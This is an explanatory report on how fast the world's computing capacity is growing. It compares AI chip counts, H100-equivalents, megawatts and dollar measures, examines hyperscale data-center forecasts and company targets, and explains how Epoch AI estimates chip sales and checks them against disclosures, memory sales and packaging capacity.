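# How fast the world's computing capacity is growing: GPU production, cloud infrastructure and the limits on both

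## What is counted when people speak of computing capacity?

Computing capacity is the amount of calculation that a set of computers, whether in one building, one company or the whole world, can do in a given time. Its growth draws attention mainly because developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and a finished model needs more of them for every answer it gives. Estimates of that growth differ widely. The market research firm Synergy Research Group, in *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* (2024), found that the data centers of the largest cloud companies had doubled their capacity in four years. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI chips*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles in about nine months. These figures refer to different equipment and use different units, so readers need to know what each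 one measures to interpret it.

### From a design to a running cloud

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used in AI models. An ordinary computer's central processor (CPU) handles varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip applies the same multiplications and additions to thousands of numbers at once. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its AI chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because they developed from graphics chips. Google calls its chips TPUs, and Amazon's main line is Trainium. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

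Most of these designers own no factory and rely on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy institute IAPS. The result is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. TSMC prints that layout on round slices of silicon called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across. For the finest patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields many small rectangles of circuitry called dies.

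A processor die also needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor dies in one unit. The industry calls this step advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Google designs the general architecture of its TPU chips, while another chip company, Broadcom, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC.

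The finished chip goes into a server, a computer that also holds CPUs, ordinary memory and network connections. Servers for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, commonly hold eight GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly comes in cabinet-sized racks of 72 GPUs. Nvidia sells some servers complete, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble others.

A data center is a building or group of buildings that supplies such machines with electricity, cooling and network links. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in a 72-GPU Blackwell rack use over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pipe liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips.

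Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Market Tracker* describes hyperscalers as a small group of companies that operate global networks of massive data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead, with 58 percent of all hyperscale capacity between them, according to the firm's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. Meta, Alibaba, Tencent and Oracle come next. Hyperscalers use part of their capacity for their own products. Several also rent computing to customers over the internet, a business known as the cloud, and these customers include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies keep servers on their own premises or rent space in colocation centers, which supply room, power and cooling to many firms.

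### Chips, operations, megawatts and dollars

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure computing capacity, but "chip" can mean different things. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. He was counting processor dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so Epoch AI interprets the figure as three million chips. The label "GB200" can cause a similar mistake, since one GB200 unit combines two B200 GPUs with a CPU. A bigger weakness is that a count gives every chip equal weight, even though Nvidia's B200 can do about seventeen times as many operations per second as the H20, a slowed-down chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

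Operations per second correct for this. Epoch AI adds unlike chips together by converting each into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

The divisor is the speed of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but the listed figure is for calculations that use "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. Most users cannot use this shortcut, so Epoch AI halves the listed figure. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them per second, and leading developers now commonly use 8-bit numbers.

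Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, for example, lists 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 2.33, so a million of these TPUs amount to about 2.3 million H100e. The table compares this chip with four of Nvidia's and includes the power ratings and average prices that Epoch AI uses in its chip sales data.

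| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | $12,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 400 | $12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | $11,700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | $37,000 |

H100e measures theoretical speed. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because a chip in use can fall well short of its peak, for instance while it waits for data from memory or from other chips. The number format can also affect comparisons. Google lists the same speed for 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers on an older TPU, the v5p, so the v7 is ten times as fast as the v5p with 8-bit numbers but only five times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Some work depends more on memory and on links between chips than on arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that accounts for both in inference, the running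 of finished models. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The data center industry prefers to measure capacity in megawatts. Synergy Research Group's *Data Center Capacity Trends* counts megawatts of critical IT load, which is the electric power a building can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. This unit suits a business that sells space and power, and it covers every kind of server, with or without AI chips. It does not measure how much computation the equipment performs per watt.

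Megawatt figures also measure different things, and news stories often mix them. One B200 is rated at 1,200 watts. Adding its share of the networking and the server's other parts brings the IT load to about 2,100 watts, based on Epoch AI's ratio for the 72-GPU Blackwell rack. Cooling and electrical losses raise the facility total to between 2,500 and 2,900 watts, depending on the operator. A gigawatt of IT load can therefore support about 480,000 such chips, and a gigawatt of facility power perhaps 340,000 to 400,000. These power figures are all maximums, and Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because machines stand idle or undergo maintenance.

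Dollar figures are the easiest to find, since listed companies must report their revenue and their capital spending (capex), the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. They are also easiest to misread, because the amount depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates from the components of a B200 that the chip costs about $6,400 to produce, and it sells for around $37,000. A finished data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, the same chip accounts for roughly $79,000 of investment. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the component costs of four chip designers at about $53 billion, less than half of what Nvidia alone earned from its AI computing products between February and October of that year.

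Prices also distort comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v7 is almost as fast as Nvidia's B200 at less than a third of the price, largely because the TPU figure is what Google pays its supplier, while the B200 figure includes Nvidia's profit. If a company moves a billion dollars of spending from Nvidia's chips to its own, it gets more computing, but its total spending stays the same.

### Stock, flow and doubling time

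Each of these units can describe a stock or a flow. The stock is all the capacity that exists at a given moment, and the flow is what companies add in a quarter or a year. The two can grow at different rates. Suppose an operator starts from nothing and builds 100 megawatts every year. The flow stays constant, but the stock doubles in the second year, grows by half in the third and by a third in the fourth. If the flow grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock comes to grow at the same rate. The two rates were close for the world's AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock, measured in H100e, tripled over the year, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

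A count of existing computing capacity should in principle exclude retired machines. Epoch AI does not subtract them from its chip totals because it reasons that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total even if no chip ever wore out. Estimates also depend on when capacity is counted. Epoch AI aims for its sales data to cover chips that are delivered and ready to install, which may not be running yet, while Synergy Research Group tracks data centers in operation. In its work on data centers, Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use.

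Growth rates appear sometimes as percentages and sometimes as doubling times. Capacity that grows by a fraction g each year reaches (1 + g)^T times its starting size after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 40 percent a year, g is 0.40, ln 1.40 is about 0.336, and T is about 2.1 years. Capacity that grows "2.5 times a year" ends each year at 2.5 times the size it started, so g is 1.5, not 2.5.

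| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 percent | 4 years | 2 |
| 26 percent | 3 years | 2.5 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 2.9 |
| 40 percent | 2.1 years | 3.8 |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 39 |
| 3.3 times | 7 months | 119 |

Cloud growth of 30 to 40 percent a year is faster than doubling every three to four years, though people often quote the two as the same claim. At 30 to 40 percent a year, doubling takes about 2.1 to 2.6 years. Doubling every three to four years works out to 19 to 26 percent a year. These conversions assume a steady rate, so a doubling time calculated from one exceptional year is a poor guide to the next.

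### One build-out, several growth rates

The measured growth rate depends on the unit, even for the same equipment over the same period. For the largest data center in the world, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months in IT power and seven months in computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a similar gap for the leading AI systems, whose performance doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year and hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year.

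Nvidia's sales can be compared in all four units. The next table shows totals of Epoch AI's estimates for the company's AI chips in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Power is the rated power of the chips alone, and dollars are what buyers paid for them.

| Measure | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | −3 percent |
| Dollars | $23 billion | $39 billion | +71 percent |
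| Power | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW | +91 percent |
| H100e | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | +185 percent |

The number of chips fell slightly in large part because Nvidia sold almost no H20s in the later quarter, down from about 274,000 in the earlier one, after the US government restricted their export to China. Without the H20, the count rises by 28 percent. Operations per second grew far more, because most of the chips Nvidia sold in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Nvidia's sales over a single year therefore shrank slightly or almost tripled, depending on the measure, and the growth rate of the wider build-out can also differ severalfold depending on the unit used.

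## Does cloud infrastructure double every three to four years?

The claim that cloud infrastructure doubles every three to four years refers to capacity in megawatts. Its clearest source is a series of Synergy Research Group press releases on hyperscale data centers. The claim describes the growth of those data centers well from 2018 to 2025, but it now looks slow as a forecast. Synergy expects their capacity to double again in three years, and Microsoft and Amazon each expect to double their own in about two. The figure of 30 to 40 percent annual growth has no single source, and it fits recent cloud revenue better than total capacity.

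### From four years to three

In April 2024, Synergy Research Group reported that the critical IT load of the world's hyperscale data centers had doubled in four years and forecast that it would double again in the next four. Synergy's headline combined the two into a general rate of doubling every four years, which news outlets repeated, as in *Report finds hyperscale data centre capacity doubling every four years* (2024) on Telecoms.com. That story also cited a forecast from the property consultancy JLL that world data center capacity would rise from 10.1 zettabytes in 2023 to 21 in 2027. This is also roughly a doubling in four years, but zettabytes measure data rather than the megawatts of IT load that Synergy counted, so the JLL forecast cannot confirm Synergy's figures.

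Synergy Research Group tracks companies that run very large services in cloud computing, search, social media, online shopping and games. It followed 19 of them at first and 21 by late 2025, and it counts both the data centers they own and those they lease. Synergy's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* (2025) explains that the firm excludes small network sites that some companies call data centers. It also discounts marketing claims about capacity that does not exist yet. Its forecasts rely largely on a list of known future sites that companies are planning, building or fitting out.

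The expected pace of growth hardly changed for a year. In January 2025, Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity to Triple by 2030, Driven by Generative AI* (2025) forecast that capacity would almost triple in five to six years, which means growth of only about 20 to 25 percent a year. The firm expected most of the extra growth to come from larger data centers. Those opening over the next four years would have almost twice the average capacity of existing ones, while the number of sites would keep rising steadily. In March it reported that capacity had last doubled in less than four years and forecast that it would do so again.

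Synergy Research Group made a larger change in December 2025, when it raised its five-year outlook and forecast that capacity would double in just over three years. Its list of future data centers had grown from 504 to 770 since March, and hyperscalers were adding 170 percent more capacity each quarter than three years earlier. Total capacity had grown more than fourfold since early 2018, doubling about every 3.8 years.

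Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, from spring 2026, shortened the forecast doubling time slightly to three years and predicted that hyperscale capacity would more than triple by 2031. Capacity that doubles every three years grows 3.2-fold in five years and fourfold in six. The two forecasts are therefore consistent if "by 2031" means early 2031, but probably imply a slowdown if it means the end of that year.

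Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (July 2026) forecasts that total US data center capacity will double in three years, and that capacity in the US buildings hyperscalers own will double in two. The two-year figure covers only the United States and excludes leased buildings, which provide about 40 percent of hyperscale capacity worldwide, so it is not a revision of the worldwide series.

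The table converts each forecast to an annual rate.

| Release | Capacity covered | Past growth | Forecast | Forecast growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Hyperscale, world | Doubled in four years | Double in four years | 19 percent |
| January 2025 | Hyperscale, world | None given | Almost triple by 2030 | About 20 to 25 percent |
| March 2025 | Hyperscale, world | Doubled in under four years | Double in under four years | Over 19 percent |
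| December 2025 | Hyperscale, world | More than fourfold since early 2018 | Double in just over 12 quarters | About 25 percent |
| Spring 2026 | Hyperscale, world | None given | Double in three years | 26 percent |
| July 2026 | All data centers, US | None given | Double in three years | 26 percent |
| July 2026 | Hyperscalers' own buildings, US | None given | Double in two years | 41 percent |

These releases describe past growth over several years, but the firm's market share figures allow a rough estimate for 2025 alone. According to TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*, hyperscalers held 44 percent of the world's data center capacity at the end of March 2025. By the end of December they held 48 percent. For that rise, hyperscale capacity had to grow about 17 percent relative to the rest in nine months, or about 24 percent at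 an annual rate. If the rest grew by 5 percent a year, hyperscale capacity grew by about 30 percent. Because the firm rounds its shares to whole numbers, either annual rate could be off by about seven percentage points. Even so, the estimate suggests that growth had already passed the 19 percent a year needed to double capacity in four years and was close to the pace in the newer forecasts.

### What a hyperscale count leaves out

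Synergy Research Group estimates that just over half of the world's data center capacity was outside the hyperscale group at the end of 2025, with 32 percent on companies' own premises and 20 percent in colocation centers serving other customers.

These parts have grown much more slowly. On-premise data centers held 56 percent of capacity in 2018, and the firm describes a long period of essentially no growth after that. If their capacity stayed exactly level, the fall in their share to 32 percent by the end of 2025 means that the world's total rose by only 75 percent, or about 8 percent a year. At that rate, the total doubles in around nine years. Part of the hyperscalers' growth therefore came from companies renting from the cloud instead of expanding their own server rooms.

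Total capacity should now grow faster because hyperscale data centers make up so much of it. If hyperscale capacity triples by 2031 and reaches 67 percent of the total, as the firm forecasts, total capacity will slightly more than double. It would then have a doubling time of roughly five years, still longer than the three to four years popularly claimed.

Some fast-growing AI companies also fall outside the hyperscale group. Synergy Research Group cites the growth of neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as one reason colocation and enterprise capacity will increase. Hyperscale figures can therefore understate the AI build-out while overstating the growth of data centers as a whole.

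Outsiders can do little to check the series, because the firm sells its detailed data and the text of its releases gives multiples and percentages but no worldwide total in megawatts. It is also unclear how much of the growth in 2025 came from widening the list to 21 companies. The number of hyperscale sites rose from 992 to 1,360 in the two years to the end of 2025, with more than half of the increase in the second year.

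Measuring capacity in megawatts also leaves out improvements in the machines. In *AI Boom Fuels Cloud Growth, but Capacity Constraints Loom*, Kerner (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's data centers delivered nearly four times as much computing per unit of electricity as they had five years earlier. At that rate, the computing capacity of a Google data center with constant power would have grown about 32 percent a year.

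### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google report

Microsoft and Amazon have both described the growth of their entire fleets, which gives a partial check on the series. In January, Microsoft (2025) told investors that it had more than doubled its data center capacity in three years. In October, Microsoft (2025) forecast that it would roughly double its total data center footprint over the next two years and raise its AI capacity by over 80 percent in a single year. Doubling in two years requires growth of 41 percent a year, so Microsoft expected its AI capacity to grow about twice as fast as its total footprint.

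Microsoft's recent construction is consistent with that forecast. The company reported adding more than two gigawatts of capacity in the twelve months to mid-2025. It then added nearly one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. By July 2026 it had added another gigawatt in a quarter and still expected to double its capacity in two years, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*.

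Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a similar record. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027, according to Computer Weekly. Amazon said it had added 3.8 gigawatts in the previous twelve months. It specified the end of 2027 in its 2026 letter to shareholders, and *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026) reported the same target in July. Doubling capacity between October 2025 and the end of 2027 requires growth of about 37 percent a year.

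Executives made these statements to investors and had reason to present growth favorably. They also did not specify whether the gigawatts covered IT load alone or the whole facility. That would matter when comparing the two companies, but it has little effect on a doubling time if cooling and other overheads remain a steady share of the total.

Both companies doubled in about three years and expect to double again in about two. With Google, they hold 58 percent of hyperscale capacity. If the two companies meet their expectations, the hyperscale group will double in less than three years unless the other companies grow much more slowly. Synergy Research Group's forecast either allows for delays and slower growth elsewhere or is too low.

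Google's public statements are harder to compare because they describe use and efficiency. Kerner reported in February 2025 that Google Cloud customers were using more than eight times as much computing for AI training and inference as 18 months earlier, which corresponds to a doubling every six months. But customers' use can grow much faster than Google's fleet if that use starts from a small base, or if Google shifts machines from its own products to customers.

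### Where 30 to 40 percent a year fits

The claim that cloud infrastructure grows by 30 to 40 percent a year does not appear to come from any single publication. It may have come from financial reporting, because several measures of the cloud business have grown at about that rate.

The revenue figures below for late 2024 come from Kerner and Microsoft. Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Bishop's *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (2026) and Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing platform, while "Microsoft Cloud" also includes software subscriptions. The figure for worldwide spending comes from *Data Center Capex Up 59 Percent on Continued AI Investment*, by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group. The hyperscale rates follow from the multiples that Synergy Research Group gave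 in December 2025.

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue | Q4 2024 | 19 percent |
| Google Cloud revenue | Q4 2024 | 30 percent |
| Azure revenue | Q4 2024 | 31 percent |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | Q3 2026 | 30 percent |
| AWS revenue | Q3 2026 | 39 percent |
| Azure revenue | Q3 2026 | 48 percent |
| Worldwide data center capital spending | Q3 2025 | 59 percent |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending per quarter | Q3 2022 to Q3 2025 | About 41 percent |
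| Hyperscale capacity added per quarter | Q3 2022 to Q3 2025 | About 39 percent |
| Total hyperscale capacity | Early 2018 to Q3 2025 | Just over 20 percent |

Revenue is a poor substitute for capacity, even though it is the most natural reading of the question. AWS doubled its power capacity between 2022 and 2025, an average of about 26 percent a year, but its revenue was growing by only about 20 percent a year in late 2024 and in the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that revenue growth then rose to 37 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

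Part of the explanation is that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, so 2026 revenue partly reflects earlier construction. AI services accounted for 13 of the 31 percentage points of Azure's growth in late 2024, and Microsoft could not meet all the demand for them. A provider with unmet demand can also raise its revenue faster than it adds megawatts, for instance by filling idle machines or selling services that earn more per megawatt.

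Only one megawatt measure in the table, the capacity that hyperscalers add each quarter, falls within the range. Total capacity grew about half as fast because the new sites joined a large existing base. As long as additions keep growing by almost 40 percent a year, growth in total capacity will move toward that rate, which is one reason to expect shorter doubling times than in the past.

Total hyperscale capacity has grown by less than 30 to 40 percent a year over the long run. Synergy Research Group found that it increased just over fourfold between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. Growth of 30 percent a year would have made it about seven times as large over that period, and 40 percent more than twelve times.

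The range of 30 to 40 percent a year also conflicts with the doubling claim, because doubling every three to four years means growing by only 19 to 26 percent a year. After six years, capacity would be 2.8 to 4 times its starting size at the slower rates and 4.8 to 7.5 times at the faster ones.

Even if growth of 30 to 40 percent a year is wrong for the past decade, it may be the better guide to the largest operators over the next two years. Microsoft's and Amazon's targets imply growth of about 41 and 37 percent a year.

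### Is three years still too slow?

The forecast doubling time has tended to lengthen or shorten as the list of future data centers it is based on has changed. That list held 440 sites in April 2024 and almost 800 two years later. It includes only projects the firm knows of, so the method can underestimate growth when companies announce new projects quickly. It can also overestimate growth, since companies may delay or cancel projects because of power shortages or local opposition.

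The research firm SemiAnalysis expects much faster growth. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that companies will add 50 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide in 2027. They reported that Brad Gerstner, of the investment firm Altimeter, thought their earlier forecast of 43 gigawatts was too high and guessed about 25.

A rough calculation converts these numbers into doubling times. Synergy Research Group counts about 45 gigawatts of future IT capacity in the United States. If that is enough to double the country's total, the United States has at most about 45 gigawatts today. Well over half of all capacity is American, so the world has less than 90 gigawatts now and might have about 100 at most by the start of 2027. Adding 25 gigawatts would then increase capacity by at least a quarter, a rate that doubles it in about three years. Adding 50 would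 increase it by at least half, which doubles it in less than two years. The comparison assumes that both firms define a gigawatt of capacity the same way.

Evidence from construction sites suggests a figure above 25 gigawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 gigawatts, that were in an advanced stage of construction in October 2026 and due for delivery in 2027. Several hundred other sites were well advanced. Gerstner's guess could be right only if many of the 40 campuses finished late or almost nothing else opened in 2027.

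## How are AI chips counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

The fastest growth rates quoted for computing capacity are based on counts of AI chips rather than on megawatts. Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers them, mostly by dividing revenue by price. Its counts for Nvidia, which supplies over 60 percent of the computing power, are within about 15 percent of figures Nvidia has disclosed. There is less evidence for other chip designers, and Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was 1.8 times too high.

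### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and splits it into computing and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). From February to October 2025, data center revenue was $131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion came from computing and $20.4 billion from networking. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the computing revenue, and software and cloud services for the rest.

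The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial ones when they present results to investors. They said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and accounted for nearly 70 percent of data center computing revenue in the following quarter. By October, the B300, an upgraded B200 with more memory, made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

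Prices are harder to establish, because Nvidia no longer publishes list prices for its leading chips. Epoch AI instead collects press reports, analysts' estimates and executives' remarks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang mentioned a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200 in March 2024. Analysts' estimates for a 72-GPU rack work out to between $36,000 and $49,000 per GPU, but part of that pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200.

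Dividing each chip model's revenue by its price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100e. The table shows the result for July to September 2025, using units and average prices from Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data. The revenue column is units multiplied by average price.

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | 90 percent interval | H100e |
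|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 461,000 to 638,000 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 298,000 to 404,000 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 104,000 to 155,000 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 14,000 to 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

For the B300, $23.3 billion divided by $43,000 gives about 541,000 chips, and each counts as 2.53 H100e. The total of $39.5 billion is plausible, since Nvidia's computing revenue averaged $37 billion a quarter from February to October and was rising.

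Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads sales evenly over each fiscal quarter and reassigns them to calendar quarters. This makes the timing less accurate when a new chip is selling faster every week. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so its computing revenue includes sales of other parts. Epoch AI reasons that these parts made up less than 10 percent of data center revenue in 2023, and widens its price ranges to allow for them.

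Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of the results. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the median. Those for Nvidia's main chips are narrower. When capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, an error of 1.5 times shifts the estimated date when the world reached a given capacity by about five months. An error of the same factor every year doesn't change the estimated growth rate.

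Errors are most likely to vary when one chip generation replaces another, because both the revenue split between them and the new chips' prices are uncertain. Nvidia is now going through another such change, as its next generation, Rubin, has only recently begun shipping. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports quarterly data center revenue of $89 billion, and Epoch AI notes that none of Nvidia's revenue through July 2026 came from Rubin.

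### Google, Amazon, Huawei and the rest

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys or what it pays for them, so Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year and said that custom AI chips made up roughly 65 to 70 percent of that. Subtracting about $1 billion that Meta reported spending with Broadcom leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives around $12 billion for 2025, but it relies on an estimate that Google accounts for about 90 percent of the custom chip revenue.

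The price comes from adding up the costs of a TPU's processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to produce. Broadcom's margin of about 60 percent puts the price Google pays at around $12,000, although one research firm estimated $8,000. Epoch AI also has to estimate the mix of TPU versions, largely from conversations with experts. The uncertainty is greatest for new models such as the v7, for which Epoch's interval in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips.

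Amazon's Trainium chips offer a rare chance to check an estimate against a later disclosure. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that about a million were running at two large campuses, then guessed what share of the total those campuses held. In its data table, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded two million. In February, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure.

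The mistake had a limited effect on the world total. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so overcounting by 1.1 million chips added roughly 0.7 million H100e, or about 5 percent of the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported at the time. But the mistake shows that even a good view of a company's largest sites can lead to a poor estimate of its whole fleet.

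For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, who disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascends for 2025, Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, without imported dies or memory. Epoch AI chose 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. Its interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for the year reflects little of this disagreement, since 200,000 of Huawei's better chips would equal only about 150,000 H100e. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its Huawei intervals too literally.

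AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it does not regularly report their sales separately from those of its other data center products. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon is unusual in reporting how many chips it sells. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of those to Cambricon's main AI chip.

The dataset leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq, as well as gaming GPUs. Epoch AI believes the missing AI chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. As of February 2026, the dataset also left out Amazon's new Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

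### Checking the counts against other records

Nvidia's disclosures are the best test of these estimates. Huang's figures for shipments through October 2025, excluding China, amount to four million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and three million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is only 2 percent too low, but it undercounts Blackwells, which are much faster, so its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is about 7 percent too low.

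The Hopper comparison is not fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it set Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test. Epoch AI may have undercounted Blackwells by setting their prices too high or assigning too much revenue to Hopper. If many of the Blackwells were the cheaper and slower B100, the chip count would be too low, but the estimate of computing power would be closer to correct.

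Estimates of chip purchases match Epoch AI's count less closely. The research firm Omdia, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle bought 975,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about 36 percent of the 2.7 million Hoppers in Epoch AI's count. Yet Nvidia attributed 45 to 50 percent of its data center revenue to large cloud companies in the quarters of that year for which it gave a figure. Either Omdia's estimates are too low or Epoch AI's count is too high. Huang's total supports Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI uses Omdia's numbers only to divide purchases among the companies.

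Memory sales provide a check on estimates of AI chip production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates the value of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips by multiplying the number of chips by the memory in each and the price of that memory, with an allowance for units ruined during packaging. Chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would have required about 90 percent of the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025, up from 66 percent of a smaller market in 2024. Doubling the chip count would imply far more memory than existed, while halving it would leave more than half of the memory without an obvious buyer, especially since the United States had restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024.

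Packaging capacity gives a tighter limit for one period. The same four designers' chips would have filled 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. But the capacity figures are analysts' estimates, and the calculation includes chips that Nvidia had made but not sold. Reuters reported about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Export controls had also left Nvidia with H20s that it valued at $1.9 billion. Dividing that value by Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports and supports Epoch's cost model.

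Customs records are hard to use for counting AI chips, even though most of the chips cross a border. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that US imports under the customs code for GPUs were far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. This is probably because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on larger boards, which are recorded under other codes. The United States and Taiwan also classify the same goods differently.

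The Federal Reserve Board economists therefore combined three broader codes for servers, graphics cards and parts. Worldwide trade in these goods reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, about four times Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's AI chip sales. The codes also cover ordinary computer equipment, and some goods are counted more than once. Mexico, for example, assembles servers for the US market, so parts it imports are counted again when they go to the United States in a finished machine. S&P Global (2026) reports $28.4 billion of server imports from Taiwan to Mexico.

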